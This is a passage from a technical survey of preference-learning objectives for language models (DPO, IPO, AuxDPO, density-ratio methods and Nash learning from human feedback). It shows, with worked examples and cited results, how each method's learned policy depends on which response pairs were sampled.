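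Triangle-curl also depends on the sampling. It is 1.07, 0.59 and 0.23 for the three distributions in the table of fits. The third distribution has the lowest value but gives by far the worst estimate for responses 1 and 2. Three draws from it rarely produce three different responses, so the violation adds little to the average. A low triangle-curl shows that Bradley–Terry can fit the comparisons that are common in the data, but its estimate for a rare pair can still be far off.

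Wills and colleagues connect the loss to behaviour through *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often training raises the probability of the response a person prefers relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. If all three pairs in the running example are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 70%. DPO reaches 63% because it ranks the pair 1–2 the wrong way round. They prove that the shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In this example that bound is 31 percentage points, while the actual shortfall is about 7. They note that this accuracy does not measure the quality of what the model writes, since both responses in a pair can become less probable even when their ratio moves in the right direction.

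### People with different preferences

Even if every individual follows Bradley–Terry, their combined preferences can violate it. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single set of scores cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations. They define the *normalized Borda count*, a form of the Borda score that explicitly includes differences between people, and with unlimited data DPO's scores give the same ranking as this count.

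Their example has two equally common types of people and three responses.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The average favours y₂ no matter how the responses are sampled, but DPO's ranking can change with the share of y₃. If y₁ and y₂ appear equally often in the data, DPO ranks y₂ above y₁ when y₃ makes up 2% of the responses and y₁ above y₂ when it makes up 4%. The order changes at about 3.7%. Almost everyone of type A prefers y₁ and almost everyone of type B prefers y₂, so the direct comparison is close to a tie, with y₂ winning 50.2% of the time. But y₁ beats y₃ 57% of the time, while y₂ beats it 52% of the time, so a few more comparisons with y₃ are enough to outweigh y₂'s tiny lead in the direct comparison.

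The example shows that a small change in the data can reverse DPO's ranking, but the reversal would barely change the model's behaviour unless β were tiny. At shares of 2% and 4%, the Borda scores of y₁ and y₂ are almost equal, so DPO would give the two responses similar probabilities in both cases. The running example is better evidence of practical harm because its fitted scores are further apart.

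DPO's ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. If everyone has the same scores but chooses more randomly, as if each score gap were half as large, DPO's ranking of y₁ and y₂ under uniform sampling reverses. The policy with the best average score does not change.

Shirali and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey. It asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). They divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's score for each option from the share who chose it. With alternatives drawn uniformly, the normalized Borda count ranked C first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. The average score ranked D first. The Borda count's top choice changed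 when they shifted a fifth of the sampling distribution's probability from some options to others (0.2 in total variation).

This calculation is based on survey answers, and nobody in the survey compared two options. Shirali and colleagues also selected the question, although they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. A shift of 0.2 is modest for preference data, since changing the model that writes the responses could easily move more probability than that. The calculation makes it plausible that ordinary political disagreement is enough for the sampling to matter, but it cannot show how often this happens with responses from language models.

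### A model that cannot express the right scores

DPO's result can depend on which pairs were compared even when the whole population follows one Bradley–Terry model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where the language model cannot represent the true scores. DPO's derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, but a real language model has far too few parameters for that.

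Let R be the set of scores that the model can express, and n(y, y′) the number of comparisons of y with y′. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds

$$\arg\min_{r \in R}\; \sum_{y,\,y'} n(y,y')\; \text{KL}\Big(P(y \succ y') \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\Big).$$

This is the sum of weighted divergences from the loss decomposition of Pukdee and colleagues, with the search limited to R. DPO projects the true scores onto R by picking the nearest point in R, and the pair counts determine how distance is measured. If the true scores lie outside R, changing the counts moves the nearest point.

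Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). People's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions

$$\pi(\text{best}) : \pi(\text{middle}) : \pi(\text{worst}) = e^{-\theta} : e^{\theta} : 1.$$

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, so the model cannot rank both above the worst response.

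Suppose most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. People prefer the middle one 73% of the time, so DPO raises θ to match that rate, which also lowers the probability of the best response. The results for different pair counts at β = 1 are as follows.

| Comparisons of best–middle / best–worst / middle–worst | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 / 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
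| Only middle–worst | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Only best–middle | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| Only best–worst | −2.00 | 1.75 |

Gopalan and colleagues report the results in the first two rows, and the others follow from the projection. In the first row, training on accurate preferences makes the model worse. The probability of the best response drops from 0.33 to 0.21, making it the least likely of the three. A model that could set each probability separately would reach an average reward of 1.58 for any comparison counts that link all three responses.

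Better coverage would not help here, because the reference policy already gives every response an equal probability of one third and the first two rows include all three pairs. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that covering every response does not guarantee that DPO finds the right policy. With RLHF, by contrast, they find that if the reward model has learned the true rewards, optimising the policy against them cannot lower the average reward below its starting value, however limited the policy is.

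### Adding offsets to the scores

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an adjustable offset δ(y). The fitted gap between two responses is then the difference in their DPO scores plus the difference in their offsets. The offsets can account for the parts of people's preferences that the model cannot express, and developers discard them after training.

Without a restriction, the offsets could account for all the preferences and the model would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

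$$\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0.$$

The gradient measures how the log-probability of y changes with each of the model's parameters. The condition means that if the offsets were used as rewards, a small step of RLHF from the reference policy would leave every parameter unchanged. The offsets can therefore absorb only reward differences that RLHF could not use to change the policy.

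In the example with one parameter, this condition requires the best and middle responses to have the same offset. If that offset is 1.5 higher than the worst response's and θ = −0.5, the scores are exactly 2, 1 and 0. Every divergence in the sum is then zero, so the pair counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reached an average reward of 1.20 with both the balanced and the imbalanced counts.

AuxDPO still falls well short of what the one-parameter model can do. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it matches RLHF when β is large, because the policy then stays close to the reference and a linear approximation is accurate. Their reported numbers use β = 1, where the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has θ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore achieves a little under half of the available gain. It removes the dependence on pair counts in this example, but its solution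 is approximate.

For a full-sized language model, the exact condition is too computationally demanding to impose over the whole dataset, so Gopalan and colleagues replace it with a penalty computed on each training batch. They also cap the offsets and add a term that stops them from all shrinking to zero. The extra gradients take up memory, so with an eight-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

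They tested AuxDPO on three small open models. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When they trained it on part of MMLU-Pro, the figures were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model rates a good response above a bad one, training on UltraFeedback improved the same model's accuracy by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. AuxDPO did best in nearly all their comparisons, but IPO did better for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

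These are large gains, but the benchmark experiments did not vary how often each pair appeared, so they cannot show that lower sensitivity to the sampling caused the improvement. It is also unclear how much the limitation affects large models in practice. Gopalan and colleagues note that a typical dataset has far fewer pairs than the model has parameters, so the model may well be able to match every comparison in the data. Its limits would then matter mainly for responses outside the data. They did find that AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was significant when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, which is where the theory predicts the limitation to be most severe.

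AuxDPO also does not help with preferences that no scores can represent, because a DPO score plus an offset is still one number per response. In the running example, offsets could at best let the model reach the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, whose ranking still depends on how pairs were sampled.

### Differences that annotators miss

Votes can also violate Bradley–Terry when everybody agrees about which response is best. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who have limited time and attention. An obvious mistake is easy to spot, but a fluent answer with a subtle error may look as good as a correct one. People then split nearly 50:50 even though they would strongly prefer the correct answer if they had studied both. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

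$$\ell(y,y') = \eta(y,y') + \alpha(y,y')\,\big[R(y) - R(y')\big],$$

where R is the value people would assign after careful thought, α is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default tendency, such as picking whichever answer comes first.

If α is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, the votes follow Bradley–Terry with every score multiplied by α, so the ranking is correct. If α varies from pair to pair, the log-odds around a triangle of three responses generally do not sum to zero, and no scores can reproduce them. If people favour a familiar format by default, and to the same degree in every comparison, the reward model learns to value the format. This error is harder to detect because Bradley–Terry can still fit the votes perfectly.

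In Xing's example, three responses have careful values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for the best response over the middle one, ε for the best over the worst, and 5ε for the middle over the worst, so the majority prefers the better response in every pair. When ε is small, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If all pairs are equally common, the best response scores 2.67ε above the worst, and the middle one scores 3.33ε above it. The fit ranks the middle response first because people notice its advantage over the worst response so easily.

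At ε = 0.4, these log-odds correspond to win rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88, almost the same as in the running example. The running example's table could therefore come from people who all rank response 1 first, response 2 second and response 3 third, but who find some differences harder to see than others. If so, response 1 is the right answer, and the success of response 2 under equal sampling is a mistake. The same table could also come from people who really disagree, as in the populations described earlier, and then there is a reasonable case for response 2 as a compromise.

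Xing proves that this ambiguity is more general. For any proposed set of values, some combination of attention and defaults would produce exactly the observed votes. If defaults can be ruled out, then because attention is never negative, the majority in each pair favors the response that people would prefer after careful thought, unless the pair receives no attention. A method based on majorities would then get the ranking right where Bradley–Terry gets it wrong, but it still could not recover the size of the differences in value.

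When annotators are less attentive, it takes many more votes to identify the better of two responses. For at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's lower bound is 21 votes when attention multiplied by the gap in value is 0.4. If attention falls to a tenth of that level with the same gap in value, the bound rises to about 2,000.

Xing also looked for violations of Bradley–Terry in votes from Chatbot Arena. After Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes remained, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. In simulated votes that followed Bradley–Terry, sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of simulations reached the observed figure. The evidence was weaker when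 Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

So the arena votes probably violate Bradley–Terry, but only slightly. In the running example, with equally common pairs, the same calculation gives a cyclic share of 31%. A different choice of pairs would probably cause much smaller errors in a leaderboard that ranks whole models than in the running example. Xing also notes that the violation may not come from limited attention, because pooling different prompts and annotators can also produce it.

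An experiment on visual judgments gives more direct evidence that attention or ability varies. Xing used existing data from 25 people who decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and found that some were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. This counts against the timing method of Echenique and colleagues, which assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing, although differences in eyesight or effort could also explain the variation. Response times gave information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none.

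The arena result is weak evidence about individual prompts, which are what DPO learns from. A leaderboard averages each model's performance over thousands of questions, so deviations from Bradley–Terry in opposite directions can cancel. Preferences on a single contentious question could be much further from Bradley–Terry than the arena's totals. Measuring this gap would take many votes on every pair of responses to the same prompt, which few public datasets provide.

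## Objectives that drop the Bradley–Terry assumption

DPO's solution depends on which pairs people compared because the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce most preference tables. Dropping that model does not always remove the dependence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to work with any preference table, and it has a unique solution for each one. But that solution depends on the Borda scores, so in the running example it changes with μ about as much as DPO's does.

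### What IPO returns

IPO looks for the policy whose responses most often beat a response drawn from μ, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,B(y) - \frac{1}{c}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where B is the Borda score and a larger constant c means a weaker penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

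$$J(\pi) = \frac{\log Z}{c} - \frac{1}{c}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,c\,B(y)}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The last divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The population optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy times the exponential of a constant times the Borda score.

In the running example with a uniform reference policy, IPO puts response 1 first only if response 3 makes up less than 25% of the sample, which is where the Borda leader changes. The table gives IPO's policy for c = 5 and compares how much more often IPO and DPO (at β = 1) give response 1 than response 2.

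| Shares of responses 1 / 2 / 3 in μ | IPO's policy | Response 1 relative to 2, IPO | Response 1 relative to 2, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33% | 0.40 / 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 45 / 45 / 10% | 0.50 / 0.37 / 0.12 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| 10 / 10 / 80% | 0.22 / 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, although only DPO assumes Bradley–Terry, because IPO also has to compromise between pairs. For each record, IPO takes the gap h between the winner's and the loser's log-probability ratios and minimises (h − c/2)². If a share P of people prefer y to y′, the target for the gap between y and y′ is c/2 in their records and −c/2 in everyone else's, so the average target is c(P − 1/2). At c = 5, the targets in the running example are 0.5 for response 1 over 2, 0.5 for response 1 over 3, and 2.0 for response 2 over 3. But the gap for 1 over 3 must equal the sum of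 the gaps for 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, which would be 2.5 under these targets, not 0.5. IPO's compromise depends on how often each pair is sampled. Under equal sampling, its gaps imply win rates that are each off by 0.133, compared with 0.136 for the Bradley–Terry fit.

IPO can therefore match every comparison only if the table has the form P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + s(y) − s(y′), for some score s. For these tables, IPO's solution does not depend on the sampling distribution μ, just as DPO's does not for Bradley–Terry tables. A Bradley–Terry table with three or more responses generally does not have this form, so IPO can depend on μ where DPO does not. In the modified example, where response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.931, DPO at β = 1 makes response 1 exactly 1.5 times as probable as response 2 for all three choices of μ in the table. IPO at c = 5 makes it 1.47, 1.59 and 1.25 times as probable.

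Tang and colleagues find the same contrast when they start from reward modelling. The reward that minimizes a squared loss is the average win rate against μ, whatever the preferences are. For DPO's logistic loss, they give a formula for the minimizing reward only when Bradley–Terry holds. IPO has the advantage that its optimum is known for every table of preferences. This makes the dependence on μ easier to see but does not remove it.

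### What IPO improves

IPO was designed for a different problem. DPO tends to drive a response's probability to zero when that response loses every recorded comparison. With two responses sampled equally and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives a unanimous winner a probability of σ(c/2), which is 0.62 at c = 1 and 0.92 at c = 5. Unanimous records are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen voters will all pick it about half the time.

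Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses with one vote per pair, where the votes happened to form a consistent ranking. DPO always ended up producing only the top response, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

Their other main example is harder to interpret. In a table of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. With a weak penalty, IPO picked the fourth response and DPO picked the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% entry. However, if all pairs are equally common, DPO's population optimum ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. DPO's choice must therefore have come from the particular votes drawn, unequal pair frequencies or unfinished training. The example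 is not evidence that the two objectives disagree about equally sampled data.

IPO does share DPO's gap in coverage, since its loss does not determine the probability of a response that μ never produces.

### Ranking guarantees under a fixed sample

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study which rankings IPO can guarantee. They consider the following properties:

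- A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest probability.
- Every member of the *Smith set* gets a higher probability than every response outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all win a majority against everything outside the group.
- If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the probabilities follow it.

They prove that for any sampling distribution μ fixed in advance, some preference table makes IPO violate all three of these properties. In the running example, IPO ranks response 1 first with the 45/45/10 sample. But if response 1 beat each rival with probability 0.525 and response 2 beat response 3 with probability 0.975, the same sample would give response 2 a Borda score of 0.536 and response 1 only 0.514, even though response 1 would still be the Condorcet winner.

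The first two properties hold again if μ can depend on the preferences. A Condorcet winner ranks first if μ produces it almost all the time, because the winner ties with itself and beats every other response more than half the time. If the Smith set has more than one member, μ can concentrate on a mixture of members that every member at least ties with. Responses outside the set lose to each member, so they score below one half.

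The full ranking is more sensitive to μ. Chen and colleagues construct tables in which changing μ can move the best response to any position except last. With ten responses, the best one can rank ninth if the sample consists almost entirely of the worst one. This happens when the best response beats every other response narrowly, while the other eight nearly always beat the worst.

They also prove that for some tables with a consistent majority ranking, no sampling distribution that includes every response makes IPO follow it. One such table has four responses:

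| | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Response 2 | | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Response 3 | | | 0.55 |

To keep response 1 from falling below response 2, responses 1 and 2 must make up at least half of the sample. To keep response 3 from falling below response 4, responses 3 and 4 must make up at least two thirds of it.

Strong transitivity rules out these problems. It requires that margins never shrink along the ranking, so a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and therefore against any mixture of opponents. In the running example, the higher-ranked response does worse only against response 3, so the share of response 3 in the mixture decides the order.

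Chen and colleagues argue that a helpful μ is realistic, because people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than bad ones. This may explain why IPO often works in practice, but it is little help to someone with an old dataset, where μ is already fixed. Checking whether that μ suits the preferences requires knowing the preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest first estimating the preference table from comparisons, but leave the method to future work.

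A developer who has estimated the table can also choose the opponents separately from the data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this to evaluate best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The measure is the policy's average win rate against a distribution ρ that the evaluator specifies:

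$$W(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \rho}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

This objective requires no Bradley–Terry model, but the data must identify the preference between any response the policy can give and any opponent that ρ can produce. In the running example, response 2 has the highest win rate if ρ is uniform, however lopsided the original sample was, but response 1 has the highest if ρ gives response 3 a weight of 10%. The result no longer depends on who wrote the responses, but the developer has to justify the choice of ρ.

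### Why better samples exaggerate the gaps

Even when μ doesn't change the order of the responses, it affects how strongly IPO favours the better one. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly transitive table, moving sampling probability towards the top of the ranking widens the gap between responses i and j if i's advantage over j is concentrated among strong opponents. More exactly, the condition is that, for every m, i's average advantage over j against the top m opponents is at least its average against all opponents, and for at least one m it is larger.

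In the modified running example, response 1 wins 10 percentage points more often than response 2 when the opponent is response 1 or 2, but only about 3 points more often when the opponent is response 3, because both nearly always beat it. Sampling response 3 less often gives more weight to the comparisons where the gap between responses 1 and 2 is larger. Moving from equal sampling to 45%, 45% and 10% for responses 1, 2 and 3 raises the ratio of response 1's probability to response 2's from 1.47 to 1.59, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

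The condition holds for a common kind of Bradley–Terry table, in which a few good responses compete with each other and many bad ones lose to all of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are good, and the worst good response scores at least five points above the best bad one. The condition then holds if any two good responses differ by about 0.13 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. Removing bad responses from the dataset would sharpen the model's preferences among the good ones and make its answers less varied. No particular gap is correct, since c is a free choice, but a developer who tuned c on one dataset could get a noticeably more concentrated model from another.

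Repeated training can compound these effects. In the running example with c = 5, if the model writes all the responses and the reference policy is reset to the latest model after each round, response 2 leads after one round of equal sampling and response 1 overtakes it in the second, as with DPO. After ten rounds, the model gives response 1 about 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer response 2. Chen and colleagues prove that when the reference policy moves fully with the model, the policy collapses onto one response for every strictly strongly transitive table. If majorities form a cycle, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. They observed both collapse and oscillation in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. However, they constructed the preference probabilities from the ratings, choosing a quality such as helpfulness at random for each pair, so the simulations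 show that these dynamics are possible but provide little evidence of how often real preferences form cycles. Training is more stable with a fixed reference policy, a smaller c or some responses from a fixed source.

### Learning from good and bad responses

Another group of methods aims to learn a distribution over responses rather than a score. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses a set of responses labeled good and a set labeled bad, which need not be paired. It treats them as samples from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻ respectively, and aims to train a model that matches p⁺.

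Their method, DDRO, assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-.$$

This would be true if the reference policy had written all the responses and people had marked a share t of them as good for every prompt. A candidate model π for the good responses then implies a distribution for the bad ones, π̃ = (π_ref − tπ)/(1 − t). DDRO checks both against the data. In the version that Higuchi and Suzuki implement, the loss before their practical adjustments is

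$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y)+\tilde\pi(y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\!\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y)}{\pi(y)+\tilde\pi(y)}\right].$$

Each fraction is the probability of assigning a response to the correct list, if the lists are equally long and π and π̃ describe them correctly. The loss is lowest when π equals p⁺. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches p⁺ as both lists grow, if the mixture assumption holds, the model can represent p⁺, and the ratio of π̃ to π stays within fixed limits. They assume nothing about how people compare two responses.

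The theorem's error bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the shorter list's length, but its constant contains 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response it can produce. If each word of a possible 100-word answer has probability one half given the words before it, m is at most about 10⁻³⁰ and the constant exceeds 10⁶⁰. The theorem therefore describes what happens with unlimited data but gives no useful guarantee for a real dataset.

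DDRO was also unstable in training, with sudden spikes in the gradients that Higuchi and Suzuki limited by passing each term of the loss through another function. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that this changes the objective, so the consistency theorem no longer covers the version people would use.

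They trace the instability to the ratio p⁻/p⁺, which has no upper limit. Their method, RDRO, uses the ratio of p⁺ to the whole mixture instead, which can never exceed 1/t. Let T be the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), and let φ(T) = log(1 + e^T). The loss for each response is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{good response:}\quad & (1+t)\,\varphi(T) - T,\\
\text{bad response:}\quad & (1-t)\,\varphi(T).
\end{aligned}$$

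Training raises the probability of a good response until it reaches 1/t times its reference value, so at t = 0.5 it can at most double. For bad responses, the loss keeps falling as their probability falls, but the push to lower it weakens. Takahashi and colleagues prove consistency under the same mixture assumption, and their bound does not contain 1/m². The bound still shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, but its constant is much smaller.

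### What the benchmarks show

Higuchi and Suzuki trained models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on two versions of UltraFeedback. DDRO matched or beat two other methods for unpaired data on four of five benchmarks, but one of those methods, KTO, did slightly better on AlpacaEval. When Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired dataset into separate good and bad responses, DDRO did about as well as or slightly better than DPO with the original pairs, even though DDRO did not use the links between winners and losers.

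Takahashi and colleagues compared length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and unpaired data, RDRO scored 17.3%, DDRO 15.7% and KTO 9.3%. On a second dataset, which had both a good and a bad response for every prompt, RDRO was no better than DDRO. DPO, trained on the pairs from that dataset, scored 12.4% to RDRO's 8.8% with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 10.1% to RDRO's 12.7% with a Llama model of the same nominal size. Takahashi and colleagues describe RDRO as competitive on the larger models, but model family seems to matter more than size here.

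These benchmarks measure whether another language model judges the answers favorably or whether the answers are correct, not whether the trained model has converged to p⁺. Performance also changed little when Takahashi and colleagues varied t. This is convenient for developers, but t helps define the distribution the method is supposed to recover, so a test of recovery should be sensitive to it.

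### Where the preferred distribution comes from

Takahashi and colleagues use "true human preference" to mean p⁺, the distribution of preferred data defined by an annotator, and explain that they do not mean a preference shared by everyone. The generator of the responses shapes this distribution too, as a calculation for paired data shows. Suppose that both responses in each comparison come from μ, the winners go into the good list and the losers go into the bad one. A response can enter the good list from either position in the pair, so

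$$p^+(y) = 2\,\mu(y)\,B(y), \qquad p^-(y) = 2\,\mu(y)\,\big(1-B(y)\big).$$

An equal mixture of these distributions is exactly μ, so the mixture assumption holds with t = 1/2 if the reference policy wrote the responses. In that ideal case, the methods would converge to the following policies in the running example.

| Shares of responses 1 / 2 / 3 in μ | Shares in the preferred distribution p⁺ |
|---|---|
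| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3% | 37.8 / 40.0 / 22.2% |
| 45 / 45 / 10% | 50.0 / 44.6 / 5.5% |
| 10 / 10 / 80% | 11.8 / 16.2 / 72.0% |

In the last row, a perfectly trained model gives response 3 72% of the time, although 60% of people prefer response 1 to response 3 and 90% prefer response 2 to it. Response 3 makes up most of the winners because it made up most of the candidates, and it often won against another copy of itself. The estimate is consistent, but the quantity it estimates mostly reflects how often the generator produced each response. Pukdee and colleagues avoid this by using the win rate within each pair, which divides out how often the pair appeared, whereas p⁺ counts wins without that division.

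Dividing p⁺ by μ gives twice the Borda score. This removes the direct effect of how often each response appeared, but a response's score still depends on the responses it was compared with. Even without the Bradley–Terry assumption, p⁺ doesn't capture every preference pattern that Bradley–Terry excludes. For example, if majority preferences form a symmetric cycle and μ is uniform, every Borda score is 1/2 and p⁺ is uniform. The same p⁺ results when every pair splits 50:50, so a method that recovers only p⁺ cannot distinguish these two cases.

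Labels for single responses avoid the dependence on opponents. If people approve of response y with probability a(y), regardless of what else they have seen, then p⁺(y) is proportional to μ(y)a(y). Dividing by μ(y) therefore gives the approval rates up to a constant, even though p⁺ itself depends on how often μ produces each response. Suppose people approve of one response 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If μ produces them equally often, the first makes up 80% of the good list. If μ produces the second 90% of the time, the first makes up only 31%, but dividing by μ still gives a 4:1 ratio of approval rates.

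The result changes again if the reference policy did not write the responses. With t = 1/2, a uniform reference policy and the 10/10/80 sample of paired data, RDRO's loss is lowest at about 31%, 40% and 29% for the three responses. This is far from p⁺, so the consistency theorem no longer applies, but most people would probably prefer this policy to one that puts 72% on response 3.

The published experiments resemble this case more than the ideal one, since UltraFeedback collects answers from a pool of other models. Language models also labeled much of the data, including both UltraFeedback versions that Higuchi and Suzuki used. Another problem, which Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the share of good responses can vary from prompt to prompt. They suggest estimating it separately for each prompt.

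### A target language model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) presents alignment as learning a distribution from comparisons, and tries to define that distribution without reference to who wrote the responses. It posits an ideal language model π* and assumes that

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\pi^*(y)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y)^\gamma + \pi^*(y')^\gamma}$$

for some γ > 0. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with γ log π*(y) as the score. What the approach drops is the separate notion of reward, along with RLHF's aim of maximising it. As the data grow, RLHF must either weaken its penalty until the model gives only the highest-scoring response, or keep the penalty and never fully learn from the data. A target distribution avoids that choice.

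The simplest of the three proposed methods minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(l_i)}{\pi(w_i)}\right)^{\gamma}\right),$$

where w_i and l_i are again the winner and loser in record i. This is DPO's loss without the reference policy, which returns in practice as a separate penalty. The second method first trains a reward model and then makes the language model match its predicted preferences. The third brings the language model close to an estimate of π* in a way that resembles RLHF with an extra term rewarding varied answers.

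The main theorem for the first method, without the penalty, bounds its divergence from π* by a constant times

$$\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, Π is a finite set of candidate models that contains π*, and C measures coverage. C is large when two models can agree on the scores of responses from μ but disagree on those from π*. The theorem also requires the scores to be bounded. Skewed sampling then raises the amount of data needed, in proportion to C, but leaves the target unchanged. The other two methods have bounds that shrink at the same rate. In experiments on summarisation and general chat, the methods generally did better than the baselines.

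If the assumptions hold, π* does not depend on μ, which is an advantage over p⁺. But the comparisons cannot determine γ, which works like β in DPO. A smaller γ turns the same 60:40 split into a more lopsided target, and every such target fits the data perfectly. The developer chooses γ, usually between 0 and 1, and therefore also chooses how concentrated the "ideal" model is.

The link between preference and probability is also questionable for text. At γ = 1, if people prefer a particular 500-word answer to a particular 20-word one by 60:40, π* must produce that exact long answer 1.5 times as often as the short one. Language models normally give any specific long text a far lower probability than a short one, because a long answer can be worded in so many ways. A smaller γ requires an even larger ratio, which makes the mismatch worse.

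*Beyond RLHF* defends the Bradley–Terry assumption as conventional and suggests the approach could extend to more general preferences. Without that extension, no π* fits the running example's table for any γ. With a uniform reference policy and β = γ, the first method has the same population optimum as DPO, so its ranking depends on the sampling in the same way.

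## Nash learning from human feedback

DPO and IPO both rank responses by how often they beat opponents drawn from μ, so their results change with μ. Munos and colleagues drop the fixed opponents in *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which first trains a model to predict the preference table and then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the running example, that policy always gives response 1, whichever model wrote the responses people compared.

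### The game and its equilibrium

NLHF replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first. A developer can build one by prompting a language model to choose between two answers, then training it on human votes. Because the preference model takes both responses as input, it does not have to score each one separately and can represent tables of pairwise preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot.

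Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. NLHF seeks

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive their probability of winning the comparison. If both choose π*, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The game is symmetric, so π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. Halpern and colleagues point out that, for one prompt with finitely many responses, π* is a maximal lottery.

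In the running example, the only equilibrium is to give response 1 every time. Response 1 ties with itself and beats both others, so a policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average. The calculation does not involve μ, so the equilibrium is the same under all three sampling distributions that changed DPO's and IPO's policies.

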